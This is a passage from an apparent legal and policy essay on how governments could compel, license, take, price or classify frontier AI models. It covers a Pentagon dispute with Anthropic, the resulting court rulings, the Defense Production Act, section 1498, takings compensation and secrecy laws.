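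Title VII of the act is much milder. Among other things, it lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 to require labs to report on their training of powerful models, their model weights and the results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model misbehave). Officials can learn from such reports what a model can do, but the reports do not let them use it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Rozenshtein thinks the order makes it harder for a lab to claim that the act has nothing to do with AI, though it does little to show that any particular Title I demand is lawful.

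### The ultimatum to Anthropic

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and already permitted offensive cyber operations, so the dispute that followed was not about them.

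In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, officials told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. The company also believed AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

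Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

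These two threats contradict each other, because one implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy and the other that it is too important to do without. They could still work, because a lab does not know which one it will face. Baker had observed that at times "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage", without anyone invoking the law. Other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

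Amodei answered on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide such access. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He also declared that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services to the Pentagon for up to six months, but cited no law that required it to.

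Negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, the Pentagon's Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract to say, "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth used two supply chain laws against Anthropic that Congress wrote to keep saboteurs out of government computer systems. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the Pentagon's national security systems, and section 4713 of Title 41, enacted in 2018, covers federal purchasing more widely. Lawfare could find only one earlier publicly reported use of either. On 9 March Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation before Judge Lin in California and the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court with exclusive jurisdiction over it.

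Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it, had denied it a hearing beforehand and had exceeded the statute. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memorandum that suggested Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see what users type. Lin also counted Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act against him, because an official who feared sabotage by a company would be unlikely to try to force its product into military use.

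The D.C. Circuit sided with the government early on. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, based her case mainly on trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

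On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and Anthropic argued that these words imply ill intent. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology industry group, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something for any reason, so the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority also found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, and it rejected the company's free speech and due process claims, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

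Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in dissent that, on this reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable is a supply chain risk. The objection is strong because nearly all commercial software comes with licence terms, and the majority's definition does not obviously distinguish an openly negotiated term from a hidden fault.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Lin's ruling also remained in effect, so the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic under one law even though a court had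 found its designation under the other illegal.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling may be more useful than Title I to a government that wants a model on its own terms, because officials need not prove that the lab has a duty to supply anything. They can shut the lab out of defence work until it gives in, a danger Anthropic describes in its rehearing petition. But a lab that can afford to lose that work can refuse to change its terms, leaving the Pentagon without the model. Other agencies got access by asking. In April, while both cases were running, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, and news reports in the court record describe the National Security Agency and NASA starting to use it.

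### Earlier access to the same model

Anthropic would have had little basis to object if the Pentagon had ordered the same version of Claude that other customers get, only sooner or in larger amounts. Agencies regularly use priority ratings for defence purchases, including software and computing services, and Rozenshtein treats this power as well established.

The answer is less clear for a model that the lab has finished but not released. If only the lab's own staff have used it, it looks like an item made for the supplier's own use, which the regulation lets the supplier refuse to sell unless Commerce directs otherwise. The lab loses that ground for refusing once it supplies the model to outsiders. Anthropic, for example, supplied Mythos Preview to selected organisations without putting it on general sale. A lab in that position could not plausibly tell the Pentagon that it does not supply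 the model, but it could still insist on the terms the other recipients had accepted, such as a promise to use the model only for defence.

### The same model without contract limits

Hegseth's actual demand was harder to classify. The government would say that removing two clauses doesn't change Claude, because its weights and abilities stay the same. Anthropic would say that the limits are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell Claude without them to anyone.

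Section 700.13 favours Anthropic because it lets a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms. The government's best reply is the allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as national defence requires. Bullock thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein leans slightly towards the government because the allocation wording is broad.

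Two facts established in Judge Lin's court would further help the government: the usage policy was purely contractual, and Anthropic could not technically enforce it or see how the Pentagon used Claude. An order to drop the clauses would therefore require no engineering work from the company and would only take away its right to complain of a breach. That is a much smaller demand than Anthropic's language about its founding values suggests, though it would also remove the company's only control over military use.

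Anthropic can argue from the purpose of the allocation power. Congress gave presidents that power so they could divide up scarce goods, and the "conditions" it had in mind were about who gets how much, not what a buyer may do with a product it already has. A court would have to read the text very broadly to extend it from rationing copper to rewriting a licence, but the wording allows that reading.

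### A retrained model

Even if the contract terms were dropped, the model would keep the refusals that Anthropic had trained into it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged more suitable access. To remove such refusals from the weights, the Pentagon would have to order retraining.

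The lab has a much stronger case against supplying a product it does not ordinarily make. Several agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, hold that Title I can force a company to accept contracts for such products. Baker replies that if Congress meant this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law", and it is not. The regulation's exception for an item the supplier does not supply also supports the lab's case.

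The government could answer that the act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, and that retraining is development. The government could add that Anthropic already builds special models for national security customers, so the company already performs the service it says it does not. This argument would be even stronger against OpenAI, which already sells GPT-6 Cyber and would struggle to argue that a slightly more permissive version is something it does not make.

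The lab could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which three justices demanded clear authorisation from Congress in the 2026 tariff case. The government would reply that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to let presidents direct private industry, so it is unsurprising to read the act as allowing compulsion. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has also argued that the doctrine should not apply in national security cases. The government's reply is convincing for priority orders, but less so for a power to redesign a company's product, which the act does not mention.

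Rozenshtein's closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an eighteenth-century law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused, concluding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". In California another magistrate ordered Apple to help unlock a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, but the FBI found another way in and dropped the case before any appeal court could rule. The government would have a stronger position against a lab, because Title I expressly grants a power to compel. But the demand would be similar, since Apple too would have had to build something to defeat its own product's protections.

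Apple also argued that forcing its engineers to write code was compelled speech, and a lab could make the same argument about retraining. Developers train a model partly by writing or choosing examples of how it should answer. If those choices are editorial, an order to train Claude to help select targets without human approval would make Anthropic express a view it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that the First Amendment protects some decisions by online platforms about what to show users, although several justices questioned how far this protection extends to decisions made by algorithms.

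The government's best reply is that nobody would take the retrained model's output for Anthropic's own speech. Officials would use the model on closed networks, knowing the Pentagon had ordered the retraining. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court let Congress require law schools to give military recruiters the same access as other recruiters, partly because no one would mistake the military's message for the school's. Anthropic could respond that the compulsion falls on the people who write the training examples, regardless of who reads the output.

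The existing rulings do not settle whether training a model is itself speech. Judge Lin protected what Anthropic had said publicly about the Pentagon, which is a separate issue. Judges also prefer to decide cases on a statute when they can, so a court would probably decide a challenge to forced retraining on Baker's statutory objection before reaching the First Amendment.

Even a valid order would bind only the company, and its engineers could resign. If nobody at the lab was willing to make the model, the company could not supply it, even though the Pentagon had a right to it.

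### A law close to expiry

Most of the Defense Production Act was due to lapse on 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding package that month postponed several such deadlines. The new date for a law on sharing information about cyber threats is 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*), and Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported that the Defense Production Act would also expire in December. In October the administration turned to the act again, to raise output of petrol and diesel (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects to this kind of use, complaining that a wartime law has become a general tool for intervening in the economy.

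The DPA Modernization Act, a House bill, would renew the law for longer, until 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill. The House bill would let presidents use Title I only for a national emergency the president has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Currently, a president can use Title I if they think an order is necessary or appropriate for national defence.

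Under the bill, Hegseth could not lawfully have carried out his threat until the president declared an emergency that the order could address. That is a modest obstacle, since presidents can declare national emergencies on their own. The bill also leaves Baker's question open, because a president who had declared an emergency could still claim that Title I covers products a lab has never made.

Phillips reports that in September President Trump said existing law, including the Defense Production Act, already gave the government enough power to handle AI threats, while experts warned that nobody had tested these powers on frontier models. Trump is right if the government needs a lab's help quickly in an emergency, for example to find and repair flaws in the electricity grid. Title I of the Act is much less useful for keeping a dangerous model from others, because its powers are meant to secure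 supplies. The closest it comes to a ban is an allocation order reserving a lab's whole capacity for the government, which would raise the problem of scarcity again.

### The European Union's requests

The European Union has a much weaker form of priority rating under its Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act. The regulation was adopted in 2024 after the shortages of the Covid-19 pandemic and has applied since May 2026. Once member states, acting through the Council, have activated an emergency mode, the European Commission may send a company a "priority-rated request" to produce or supply things the crisis has made scarce. The company can decline if it explains why. If it accepts, it must put the request ahead of its other contracts, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't.

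Refusing a valid rated order is a crime in the United States, whereas a European lab that declines a request has to explain its refusal to the Commission. The European mechanism is also better suited to masks and spare parts than to models, because it is meant to relieve shortages in the single market, and the treaties leave national security to the member states. A European government that urgently needed a model would do better to use its own law. France, for instance, can requisition by decree without the company's agreement.

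## Compulsory licences and the price of a taken model

A government that cannot seize a model or order a lab to supply it could use a compulsory licence to remove the lab's legal right to object. American law includes a very broad power of this kind, but the power cannot provide the model's weights to a government that doesn't already have them. The case law on payment matters more, because any forced taking of a model would probably lead to a dispute over its price.

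### Use first, pay later

Section 1498 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Patent and copyright cases*, lets the government use a patented invention without the owner's permission. The owner's remedy is to sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". A parallel rule covers copyright. The government can act without a declared emergency or prior negotiation. The owner cannot get an injunction, the court order that would normally stop an infringer.

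Companies that act for the government with its authorisation or consent get the same protection. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) traces this to the First World War. The original 1910 act covered only use by the United States itself. In 1918 the Supreme Court held that the act did not protect a contractor building Navy destroyers from a patent suit, and within months Congress moved the liability from contractors to the government.

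Courts are still working out how far the protection goes. In 2020 the Army agreed to buy up to 500 million doses of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine under a contract that authorised any patent infringement involved. A trial judge held that Moderna had not made 494 million of the doses "for the Government", because they went to the general public. Bloomberg's *Moderna Vaccine Patent Deal Sets Up High-Stakes Immunity Appeal* (2026) reports that Moderna agreed in March 2026 to pay the patent owners $950 million and may owe up to $1.3 billion more if it loses its appeal. Law360's *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'* reports that one appeal judge repeatedly asked at the November hearing why the vaccine work was not for the government.

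The same question could arise in cyber defence. A contractor that used a lab's patented methods to protect military networks would be safe from a patent lawsuit on either reading. If the government paid the contractor to protect private banks and hospitals, the trial judge's reading might leave it open to one.

### Crown use, TRIPS and the EU's crisis licence

Britain's version is called Crown use. Under the Patents Act 1977, a government department can use a patented invention "for the services of the Crown", or authorise a company in writing to do so. The two sides can agree terms afterwards or leave them to a court. The department must also compensate an owner who lost a supply contract as a result and had the capacity to fulfil it. In a declared emergency, the permitted purposes also include fighting a war and maintaining essential supplies.

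National powers must comply with the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property. Article 31 lets a state license a patent without the owner's consent if it has first tried to agree reasonable terms with the owner, though it can skip that step in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. The licence must be non-exclusive and limited to the purpose for which it was granted, and the owner must receive adequate payment.

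Article 73 of TRIPS, the WTO's intellectual property treaty, lets a state set aside any of its obligations under the treaty to protect its essential security interests in some circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". Saudi Arabia relied on it in a dispute with Qatar over pirated sports broadcasts. In 2020 a WTO panel accepted that an emergency existed but found no plausible connection between it and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirates. A state that overrode a foreign lab's patents to stop cyberattacks during a war could show such a connection much more easily.

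*Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025), in force since January 2026, lets the European Commission license a patent across the whole EU during a crisis. Either a health emergency or the internal market emergency mode can trigger this power. The licence must be a last resort, it ends with the crisis, and the Commission sets the payment.

The final text leaves out almost everything a government would want from a lab. It covers patents and closely related rights but not copyright, and it "does not impose any obligation to disclose trade secrets". It also excludes defence-related products. A general-purpose model probably isn't a defence-related product, but the EU's list of military goods includes software designed for military offensive cyber operations, so a version tuned for military hacking could fall outside the regulation.

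### Aircraft and antibiotics

Twice in the past, the US government used the threat of overriding patents to get what it wanted without carrying it out.

At the start of 1917, two companies' patents were holding back American aircraft production. Wright-Martin held the Wright brothers' patent on controlling an aeroplane in flight, and Glenn Curtiss's company held others. Wright-Martin was asking rival manufacturers for 5% of their sales, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. In March, a month before the country entered the war, Congress set aside $1 million to acquire the basic aircraft patents by purchase or condemnation (forced purchase with compensation).

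The government never condemned the patents. In July, after officials brokered a deal, the manufacturers formed an association and pooled their patents. Members could use all of them for a flat $200 per aircraft, most of which went to Wright-Martin and Curtiss until each had received $2 million. Together, the two companies could therefore receive four times what Congress had set aside, but they gave up the power to stop rivals from building aircraft.

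The second case followed the anthrax letters of autumn 2001. The government was paying $1.83 a tablet for the antibiotic Cipro, which the German company Bayer had patented, and wanted a large stock of it. Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, demanded that Bayer match the prices of generic drug makers, and the administration threatened to override the patent, according to California Healthline's *Bayer Agrees to Lower Price of Cipro After Thompson Demand*. Bayer agreed to sell 100 million tablets at 95 cents each, RFE/RL reported, which saved the government $88 million. The government also got options to buy two more batches, at 85 and then 75 cents a tablet.

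Thompson made this threat while saying in public that he lacked the legal authority to carry it out. According to Reason, the campaigners James Love and Ralph Nader wrote to tell him that section 1498 gave him more than enough. The text of the section supported them, but Bayer gave in before anyone had to test it. Bayer still made a good profit on the sale. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthrax Cases Reshape Drug Price Debate* quotes the head of a generic drug company, who was not a neutral source, as estimating that Bayer made 75 cents on each 95-cent tablet.

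Threatening a compulsory licence at home also made it hard for Washington to object to such licences abroad. KFF Health News' *As WTO Meeting Approaches, Developing Countries Seeking Greater Access to Drugs* (2001) reported that developing countries used the threat in their own campaign for cheaper medicines.

Bayer's position was weak because other companies already knew how to make the drug, just as the aircraft makers already knew how to build aircraft and lacked only permission. But if the government threatened to license an AI lab's patents, no equivalent of a generic drug manufacturer could produce the model.

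### A licence without the file

Model weights may not be covered by any patent or copyright that a state could license. Musser (2026) argues in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that trade secrecy is often the only legal protection available to labs. Patents can cover specific inventions, but most progress comes from better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces the weights.

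Section 1498 covers patents, copyrights and a few related rights such as plant varieties and chip designs. It does not mention trade secrets. Even if Congress added them, the section would not let the government force the owner to hand anything over, so a government that wanted the model file would have to use the seizure statutes.

Section 1498 becomes more useful once the government has a copy. If Anthropic delivered a model and the Pentagon copied it onto ten times as many servers as the contract allowed, the lab could not use copyright to stop it. People also write the software that spreads a model's calculations over many chips, so copyright protects that software and section 1498 lets the government copy it. Copyhype, a blog on copyright law, argues that taking a digital copy of a work does not give a government any of the owner's exclusive rights. On that view, a government that requisitioned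 one copy of the software would still need section 1498 to make more.

A lab whose weights the government had misused would therefore have a constitutional claim for the taking of its property, but no claim under section 1498 for its trade secrets. A patent owner has a clear statutory claim but may have no constitutional claim, because the Federal Circuit, which hears these appeals, ruled in 2006 that government patent infringement is not a taking.

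### When the government owes compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), trade secrets count as such property. Pesticide companies had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their test data, and the agency could then use one company's data in assessing a competitor's product. The Supreme Court held that this could be a taking of data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute guaranteed secrecy, but not of data submitted later, when companies had notice from the statute of how the agency might use it. A lab that had never given the government its weights, or had done so under a promise of secrecy, would have a stronger claim to compensation than one that had submitted them with such notice.

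Labs have begun to use this argument. Elon Musk's xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the company claims that the law both appropriates its secrets outright and, as a regulation, destroys their value. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that such disclosures threatened any secret. A lab challenging an order to hand over its weights would not have that problem.

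*Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) concerned the temporary taking of a business. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years to wash soldiers' clothes. The company had no other plant, so it had to stop serving its customers. The lower courts awarded rent and the cost of damage. The Supreme Court held that the company could also claim for the value of its established customers (its "trade routes"), because the government had prevented it from serving them. An AI lab could make the same claim with more force, since its customers can switch to a rival within a day.

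A government that only restricts how an owner may use property usually pays nothing. In *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), the city refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The Supreme Court found no taking, since the owner could still run the station at a profit. Courts still use the factors from that case: how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and whether the government's action resembled an ordinary seizure.

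The closest wartime precedent for a ban on a model is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close, hoping the miners would move to mines producing more useful metals. The owners lost their income for nearly three years and got no compensation, because the government had never taken possession of the mines or used them.

Emergencies are a further exception. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Court refused to make the government pay for oil depots that the Army had blown up in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. A government that deleted a model's weights as enemy hackers were about to steal them could cite this case. The case would help much less in peacetime, when the danger was only that someone might steal the weights one day.

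Some politicians think the labs have a weak moral claim to payment. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed that large AI companies give up half their stock, argues that they built their models from other people's writing, art and code without permission. The law professor Ilya Somin quotes this argument in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, endorses his reply that taking the stock would probably violate the Fifth Amendment. Sanders's argument would do little to lower an award for a taken model, because courts value the property regardless of whether its owner deserves it. It would matter if writers and artists had strong copyright claims against the lab, because a buyer would then pay less for the model.

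### What the government has paid for copied software

Just compensation normally means the price a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. Courts base it on what the owner lost, even if the government gained much more. If an agency used a copied model to prevent a cyberattack that would have caused ten billion dollars in damage, it would not owe the owner that amount.

Compensation can fall far below an owner's demand. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025), the owner of a three-dimensional graphics program wanted $200 for each of the 429,567 copies the Navy had made without a sufficient licence, or $85.9 million in total. The Federal Circuit upheld an award of $154,400, less than 0.2% of that sum. The award was based on the licence the two sides would have agreed on just before the copying began. Their earlier deal had limited the number of simultaneous users, so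 they would have priced the licence mainly by use, and few people in the Navy had used the program.

The Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026) concerned software for sharing medical records. The trial court found that the government had exceeded one of its licences by 290,334 processor cores. The contract price was $10,447 per core. The owner used prices like this to claim $3 billion to $5 billion, but the trial court awarded $12.7 million. In July the Federal Circuit agreed that the judge did not have to use the contract price, because the thousands of extra copies were unlike the use the contract covered.

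The appeal court nevertheless sent part of the award back. The trial judge had relied too much on hindsight, by imagining negotiators who already knew the government would abandon the software, and had also awarded damages that went beyond compensation. *Software Makers* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the owner has asked for a rehearing.

Both decisions concern copyright, whereas a claim for weights would rest on trade secrecy. But the Federal Circuit describes the government's infringement of a copyright as taking "essentially a compulsory, non-exclusive license". Copying a model's weights for state use is similar enough that a judge would probably start from the method used in those decisions.

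### One model, three prices

Suppose a model earns its lab $500 million a month and will be worth selling for twelve months before better models replace it. The awards below are estimates, since no court has priced a frontier model.

| What the government does | The lab's opening claim | Probable award |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks all sales for 18 days | $300 million | Nothing |
| Copies the weights for its own use | $600 million | Tens of millions |
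| Takes the model permanently and exclusively | $6 billion | About $3 billion |

If the block lasts eighteen days, as the suspension in June 2026 did, the lab loses three-fifths of a month's revenue, or $300 million. Its actual loss is smaller, because it saves some computing costs and some customers only postpone their purchases. Under *Penn Central*, the court would compare the loss with the value of the whole model. The lost revenue is 5% of the expected $6 billion, and courts have refused compensation for far larger losses. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that even a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

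The lab would have a better case if the block came at launch and drove customers to a rival for good. If government agencies had exclusive use of the model during those 18 days, the case would resemble *Kimball Laundry*, and the lab could claim rent. That rent might reach $180 million if running the model costs 40% of revenue.

If the government takes only a copy of the model, the lab keeps the original and all its private customers. Suppose the government gives 500,000 employees access to its copy, and the lab's list price is $100 per user per month. The lab would ask for $600 million for the year. If only 50,000 employees appear in the usage logs, the reasoning in *Bitmanagement* points to about $60 million. A court would deduct something for the computing that the government now pays for itself, and add something for the risk a lab runs when its weights leave its control. The Pentagon's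 actual agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million over two years, suggests a similar order of magnitude.

The main uncertainty is what the government would owe the lab if the model leaked from government servers. A trade secret loses its protection once it becomes public, so the lab could lose nearly as much as it would in a permanent taking. But the government would blame the thief, and a court may not treat a theft as a taking unless the theft was a foreseeable result of what officials did.

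**The permanent taking.** The government clearly owes compensation if it takes the weights, makes the lab delete its own copies and bars it from selling the model. The $6 billion is only revenue, however, and a buyer would pay for expected profit:

| Step | Value of the model |
|---|---|
| Twelve months at $500 million | $6.0 billion |
| After running costs of 40% | $3.6 billion |
| After discounting future income at 20% a year | $3.3 billion |
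| With an even chance that a rival halves revenue after six months | $2.9 billion |

The lab would ask for more than this, because it might have used the model to train a successor and would lose customers who would have stayed for the next version. *Kimball Laundry* supports a claim for the lost customers, but the taking in that case was temporary, and courts are less generous when an owner can in theory take the money and start again. The cost of training would not set the price either, because a buyer cares about what a model will earn.

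Timing could also shift the award by a billion dollars. If a rival released a better model two months after the taking, the government would argue that the lab had lost very little. *4DD* limits such hindsight but does not exclude it. The lab could not demand a higher price on the ground that the government urgently needed the model. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), which concerned a tugboat requisitioned during the Second World War, the Supreme Court excluded the part of the market price that the government's own wartime demand had created.

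The lab would wait a long time for any of this money. Bitmanagement sued in 2016 and lost its last appeal in 2025, and 4DD, which sued in 2015, still has no final award. Courts add some compensation for the delay, but a lab that needed the income to train its next model might not survive that long. The agency that took the model would feel little pressure to settle, because a permanent government fund, not the agency's budget, normally pays such judgments.

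## Making a model secret

A government that only wants to keep a model from others can leave it with the lab and forbid people to disclose it. American law has three main forms of secrecy, which cover information that belongs to the government, information about nuclear weapons, and inventions described in patent applications. If a lab trains a model with its own money and never applies for a patent, none of the three covers the model unless it contains information about building nuclear weapons.

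### Government information

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs how officials classify most American secrets. An authorized official can mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret after identifying the damage its disclosure could do to national security. The information must also belong to one of eight categories, including cryptology, technological matters relating to national security, and vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure.

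A model with offensive cyber capability would easily fit these categories, but the order excludes most of a lab's work because it covers only information "owned by, produced by or for, or ... under the control of" the government. Control here means an agency's authority over access to information the agency originated, so officials cannot gain control of a company's file by declaring it secret.

The order therefore doesn't cover weights that a lab trained for itself, or the lab's own description of how it trained them. If the Pentagon paid the lab to retrain the model for military use, the new weights would be "produced for" the government. Officials could then classify them, even though the original model was on public sale.

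Whether the government can classify a list of zero-days depends on who ran the model. If analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) use a licensed copy to search for flaws, they can classify the list because they produced it. If the lab runs the same search for its own purposes and gets the same list, it may warn the software's maintainers or publish the flaws. Giving the NSA a copy of the model would not obviously change that. The agency could classify its plans for using the flaws, but the lab would still have its own list.

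The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security" and from classifying anything in order to restrain competition.

### Born secret

The Atomic Energy Act applies to information whether or not the government owns it. Its "Restricted Data" category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material they need, and on the use of that material to generate energy, except data that the government has declassified. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, without any decision by an official. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) gives the example of a private citizen who sketches a weapon design on a napkin, and says the government could then claim a right to seize it.

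Restricted Data also has no expiry date, whereas officials must set one for information they classify under the executive order. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data commits a crime if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe someone will use it to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a person who "is about to" break the law.

The government has used the act to make a company's technology secret. Australian scientists developed SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, in 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*. The American enrichment company USEC later acquired the technology. A cheaper way to enrich uranium would help bomb makers as well as power companies, so in June 2001 the Energy Department announced that it had classified parts of the process. Under a 1998 regulation,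 only the energy secretary or deputy secretary could classify privately generated information, and they had to do so in writing and give public notice. The SILEX notice was the first.

The owners did not contest the decision, and the project continued despite the secrecy. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina, although arms control groups, including FAS, objected that the process could help nuclear weapons spread. A lab with classified weights might hope for similar treatment, because customers can query a model without receiving its weights, just as buyers of enriched uranium do not learn how the lasers work. But if the model's answers contain the secret, selling access to the model risks disclosing it.

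There were other cases besides SILEX. Secrecy News once reported that SILEX was the only one, then published a correction after current and former officials recalled another laser process and some fusion technology from the early 1970s. The correction also mentions a 1972 notice under which "any person" working on isotope separation was to inform the Atomic Energy Commission once a process had been shown to work. The commission would then tell them what to keep secret.

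Offensive cyber capability is not nuclear information, so the act gives the government no direct way to make a hacking model secret. The act might apply indirectly, because a general-purpose model that can attack computers may also contain a lot of knowledge about physics. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that if users could retrieve nuclear secrets from an open-weight model, the weights themselves might be born secret. If a closed model had filters that blocked such answers, perhaps only its outputs would be born secret. A government that feared a model's hacking skills could therefore look for nuclear knowledge in the model and use any it found as grounds to block the release of the weights.

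### Secrecy orders on inventions

A patent application has to explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, so a published patent for a weapon would be a set of instructions. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop publication in four steps:

1. Patent office staff compare each application with a list of sensitive subjects. The current list is classified, but a version from 1971 included solar generators and inflatable boats.
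2. They send possible matches to the agencies concerned.
3. If the head of an agency thinks that disclosure would harm national security, the commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order. A patent office notice in the Federal Register (2026) explains that the office will neither publish the application nor grant the patent while the order is in force.
4. The order lasts a year. The agency can renew it a year at a time for as long as it says the national interest requires.

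The applicant, and anyone else who knows of the invention and the order, must keep it secret. Anyone who violates the order faces up to two years in prison, and the applicant can lose the patent. The applicant can ask the government to lift the order and, if it refuses, appeal to the commerce secretary. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, thinks these challenges are unlikely to succeed because applicants may never learn why an agency objected.

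Applicants have a right to compensation for the damage an order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. They claim it first from the agency that asked for the order. If they reject its offer, they can take up to 75% of what the agency thinks fair and sue for the rest. In 1980 a House committee found that this right "appears more illusory than real". An inventor has to prove how much an invention that never reached the market would have earned.

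FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. The patent office had issued 356 new ones in the previous twelve months, nearly three times as many as the year before, and none on private inventors. Government employees and contractors receive the great majority. *Your patent sucks*, a video about secrecy orders, gives a later count of 6,543, with 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025. The NSA requested only two of the new orders in 2024 and none in the previous four years, though in the 1970s it had used them against cryptographers outside government.

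A lab can avoid the act by not filing for a patent. It has no reason to patent its weights, because it can protect them as a trade secret. It might want to patent a training method, though, and that application could lead to a secrecy order. The order might come too late, because AI researchers often post a paper as soon as they finish it. Inventors can still apply for a US patent within a year of publishing an idea, an allowance that Congress widened in reforms that took effect in 2013, so the method could be public before the patent office saw the application.

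The table applies the three laws to a lab that works without government money.

| | Weights | Description of the training | List of zero-days the lab found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
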